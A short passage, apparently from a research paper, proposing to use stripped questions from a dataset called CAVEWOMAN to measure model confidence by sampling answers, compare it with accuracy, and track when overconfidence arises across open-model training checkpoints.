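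Researchers could also use the stripped questions from *CAVEWOMAN* to test confidence, measuring it by sampling answers, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, and comparing it with accuracy at each level of stripping. If accuracy fell while the sampled answers continued to agree, the model would be overconfident in the ordinary sense. Running the same test on open models with public checkpoints would show when in training this overconfidence begins.
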